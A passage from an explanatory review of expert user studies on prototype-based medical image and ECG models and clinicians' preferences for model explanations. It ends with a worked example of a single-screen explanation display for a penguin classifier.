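Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible for this test with seven people, so every student must have accepted more of ProtoSSL's prototypes and more of its matches. The students agreed less about individual items, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They all saw the same 20 ECGs, chosen because both models had classified them correctly, so the gap might be different on other cases.

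The model that students preferred was slightly less accurate on this collection of ECGs. Song and colleagues suggest that training with labels favours patterns that separate the diagnoses well but are not typical examples of them. Their study can't confirm this, because ProtoSSL was also trained on a second collection of recordings that the other model never used.

Agreement was highest on a much easier question, whether a boxed region of a microscope image showed a cell or something else. Mohammed and colleagues asked three cell-counting experts this about 24 images, with red boxes around regions that matched CountXplain's prototypes. The reported percentages correspond to 70 of 72 answers agreeing with the prototypes' labels. The experts rated every background image as easy to classify and the cell images as slightly harder. This shows that they could recognise what was in the boxes, but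 not that they found the prototypes a good explanation of a cell count.

The need for prototypes with clinical meaning has the most support of those considered here. Readers in all three medical studies rejected some prototypes, from about 9% of ProtoSSL's to 80% of the ratings for malignant tomosynthesis prototypes. But at most ten people took part in these studies, and none of the studies tested whether replacing the rejected prototypes would improve diagnoses.

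### Would a specialist accept the match?

The breast radiologists accepted only 55% of the tomosynthesis matches and 67% of the mammogram matches. Carloni suggests that radiologists draw on other examinations and past biopsy results when they judge similarity, whereas the model learned only from images and their labels.

A better prototype doesn't always produce a better match. For one ECG showing a heart attack, all seven students accepted ProtoSSL's prototype and five accepted the other model's. When they compared the prototypes with the new ECG, six found ProtoSSL's match convincing and all seven found the other model's match convincing. A display therefore has to let experts judge the prototype and the match separately.

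Experts may also need to see more than the matching region. A standard ECG printout shows different leads (views of the heart from different electrodes) at different times, so Song and colleagues added a panel showing all 12 leads during the one second the model had matched. In the tomosynthesis study, one radiologist said comparing consecutive slices already rules out some uncertain findings. Her remark concerned a separate part of the system that locates lesions, but a patch cropped from one slice doesn't allow that comparison either. None of the studies tested whether showing more of the surroundings makes experts accept more matches.

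A prediction may be wrong even if an expert accepts the match. About a third of the malignant predictions by Carloni's model were wrong on the full test set, but the radiologist found 89% of the explanations for malignant predictions convincing. If the 30 images were typical, at least 23% of the malignant predictions were wrong but had a convincing explanation.

The low trust in the tomosynthesis model may have been partly justified. Its accuracy was about 70%, so six or seven of the 22 classifications were probably wrong. Berti and colleagues don't report trust separately for correct and incorrect classifications, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the explanations helped the radiologists distinguish the two.

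### A named finding beside the picture

One radiologist in the tomosynthesis study said that parts of the explanations were "not consistent with the semiotics" she had studied, the visual signs radiologists learn to interpret. She thought the computer "probably reads in a different grayscale". Berti and colleagues trained the model partly on copies of the images with altered brightness and contrast, which should have made it less sensitive to exact grey levels, so her explanation may be wrong. Her complaint still matters, because she could not connect the highlighted regions with the signs she knew.

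A written finding could make that connection. If a prototype were labeled "spiculated margin" (an edge with spikes), a radiologist could look for spikes and disagree if there were none. The direct evidence for this need is weak, consisting mainly of that radiologist's remark and the opinion of radiologists who thought Proto-Caps' named attributes matched their own criteria. No study described here compared the same prototypes with and without names.

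Naming prototypes also takes expert work. Carloni describes IAIA-BL, an earlier mammogram model that first identifies the type of margin and then uses it to predict malignancy. Experts had to label the margins and mark the relevant regions in training images. Having specialists name the prototypes after training would take less work, but they would need to be free to leave some unnamed.

Labeling a prototype with a diagnosis does not replace naming the finding it shows. ProtoSSL must assign a fixed number of prototypes to every diagnosis, even if none is strongly related to it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype could come from a patient with the right diagnosis but show little of what defines that diagnosis. They haven't checked how often this happens.

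### What clinicians want from explanations in general

Two other studies from 2026 asked clinicians more directly about their preferences. Neither tested prototypes, so the results may not carry over.

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts which hospital patients will die or need intensive care within a day. For each of five synthetic patients, the participants saw three kinds of explanation:

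- An attribution explanation shows how much each measurement affected the predicted risk, much like a list of contributions.
- A counterfactual explanation shows which measurements would have to change, and how, for the patient no longer to count as high-risk.
- A rule lists conditions that are enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group, much like a sufficient set.

Participants rated whether each explanation increased their trust in the model, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Attributions also scored highest for understanding and led to the most changes in participants' own rankings of the important measurements. The advantage in trust was only about 0.2 points. Because all five patients were chosen to look high-risk, the study can't show whether attributions would also increase trust in wrong predictions.

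Most participants wanted short explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred to see only the most important measurements, and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions to the full rule. Brown and colleagues write that clinicians generally prefer to see several kinds of explanation together, but only 18 of 39 participants, less than half, wanted this.

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians wanted to know whether a model was suitable for the patient in front of them. They asked where the training data came from, how many patients it included and who had been excluded. They also wanted a short summary first, with more detail on demand.

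A prototype display could answer part of that question, because each projected prototype comes from a real training case. The display could show the patient's age group or the type of scanner, as long as this did not reveal the patient's identity.

In a second paper, *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 16 interviews, so the paper adds no new participants. They found that clinicians cared most about how to use a model's output in a decision, whereas AI experts put more emphasis on performance figures. One clinician described entering an age of 70 for an unusually fit 80-year-old to see how the prediction would change.

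### Needs with little direct evidence

A breakdown that lists only a few prototypes should also state how many points the omitted ones contributed, since together they can outweigh the ones shown. Brown and colleagues found support for the short list but did not ask their participants about including the omitted points. The breakdown should give the omitted points for and against the prediction separately, because 50 points in each direction would otherwise appear as zero.

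The case for naming the main rival diagnosis is indirect. Fifteen of the 18 people who wanted several kinds of explanation included counterfactuals, so they were at least interested in what would change the answer. But Brown and colleagues' model gave only a risk score, so the alternative was always "not high-risk". A doctor choosing between two diseases may want a direct comparison. Margin contributions can provide one, but none of the expert studies above tested them.

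There is even less evidence on whether showing counter-evidence helps experts. Carloni's radiologist saw only the two most activated prototypes, although prototypes from the other class sometimes appeared further down the list. Song and colleagues showed students one prototype and one match from each model. They point out that their classifier uses all its prototypes, and that a prototype assigned to one diagnosis can count against another. The students never saw this counter-evidence, so we can't tell from their answers whether it would have helped or confused them.

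The interviews give some support for a warning about poor matches. Both clinicians and AI experts wanted clear limits on when to use a model, but they disagreed about how to enforce those limits. Some AI experts suggested blocking predictions for unsuitable patients or showing a pop-up. Some clinicians wanted to decide for themselves, and others worried that people would stop reading the pop-ups.

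A model like ProtoPNet can give a class a high probability even when the prototypes match the picture poorly. Suppose every activation in the penguin picture were a tenth as large, so that the royal beak scored 0.8 instead of 8. The class scores would fall to 11.5 for royal and 4.7 for emperor, but the softmax would still give "royal penguin" a probability of 99.9%. The warning therefore has to depend on the activations. Developers could compare them with those in correctly classified pictures and show the warning when they are unusually low.

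### One case on one screen

A single screen could meet these needs, as in this example for the original penguin picture, though nobody has tested the layout with users. The top line would read "Royal penguin, ahead of emperor penguin by 68 points." The whole picture would appear below it with patches 2 and 4 outlined, followed by this table.

| Finding | Where it matched | Activation | Favours | Points |
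|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal beak | Patch 4 | 8 | Royal | 80 |
| Royal yellow crests | Patch 2 | 2 | Royal | 30 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | Patch 2 | 3 | Emperor | 30 |
| Two other prototypes | Show details | 1 each | Emperor | 12 |
| **Lead** | | | **Royal** | **110 − 42 = 68** |

Each named finding would have two pictures beside it, the prototype and the matching patch, so an expert could judge them separately. Opening the details would show the two remaining prototypes, the weights, and, for each prototype, several other good matches and information about the prototype's source picture. A bird specialist would supply the names, and any prototype the specialist couldn't interpret would appear as "unnamed".

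The points apply only to the comparison with the emperor penguin. In a model with more species, the screen would start with the highest-scoring alternative and let the user choose another.

A line below the table would show how good the matches were. Suppose 95% of correctly classified royal penguins had a royal-beak activation of at least 5. For an activation of 8, the line would read "match within the usual range". For 0.8, it would read "weak match, compare with other evidence". The line would always appear in the same place, so users would not have to dismiss a pop-up.

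The table also shows which match is most important to check. An expert may think that patch 2 shows either the royal's crests or the emperor's neck patch, but not both. Rejecting either of those matches would leave the prediction unchanged, but rejecting the royal beak match at patch 4 would make the emperor win. The screen could therefore highlight patch 4 for the expert to check first.
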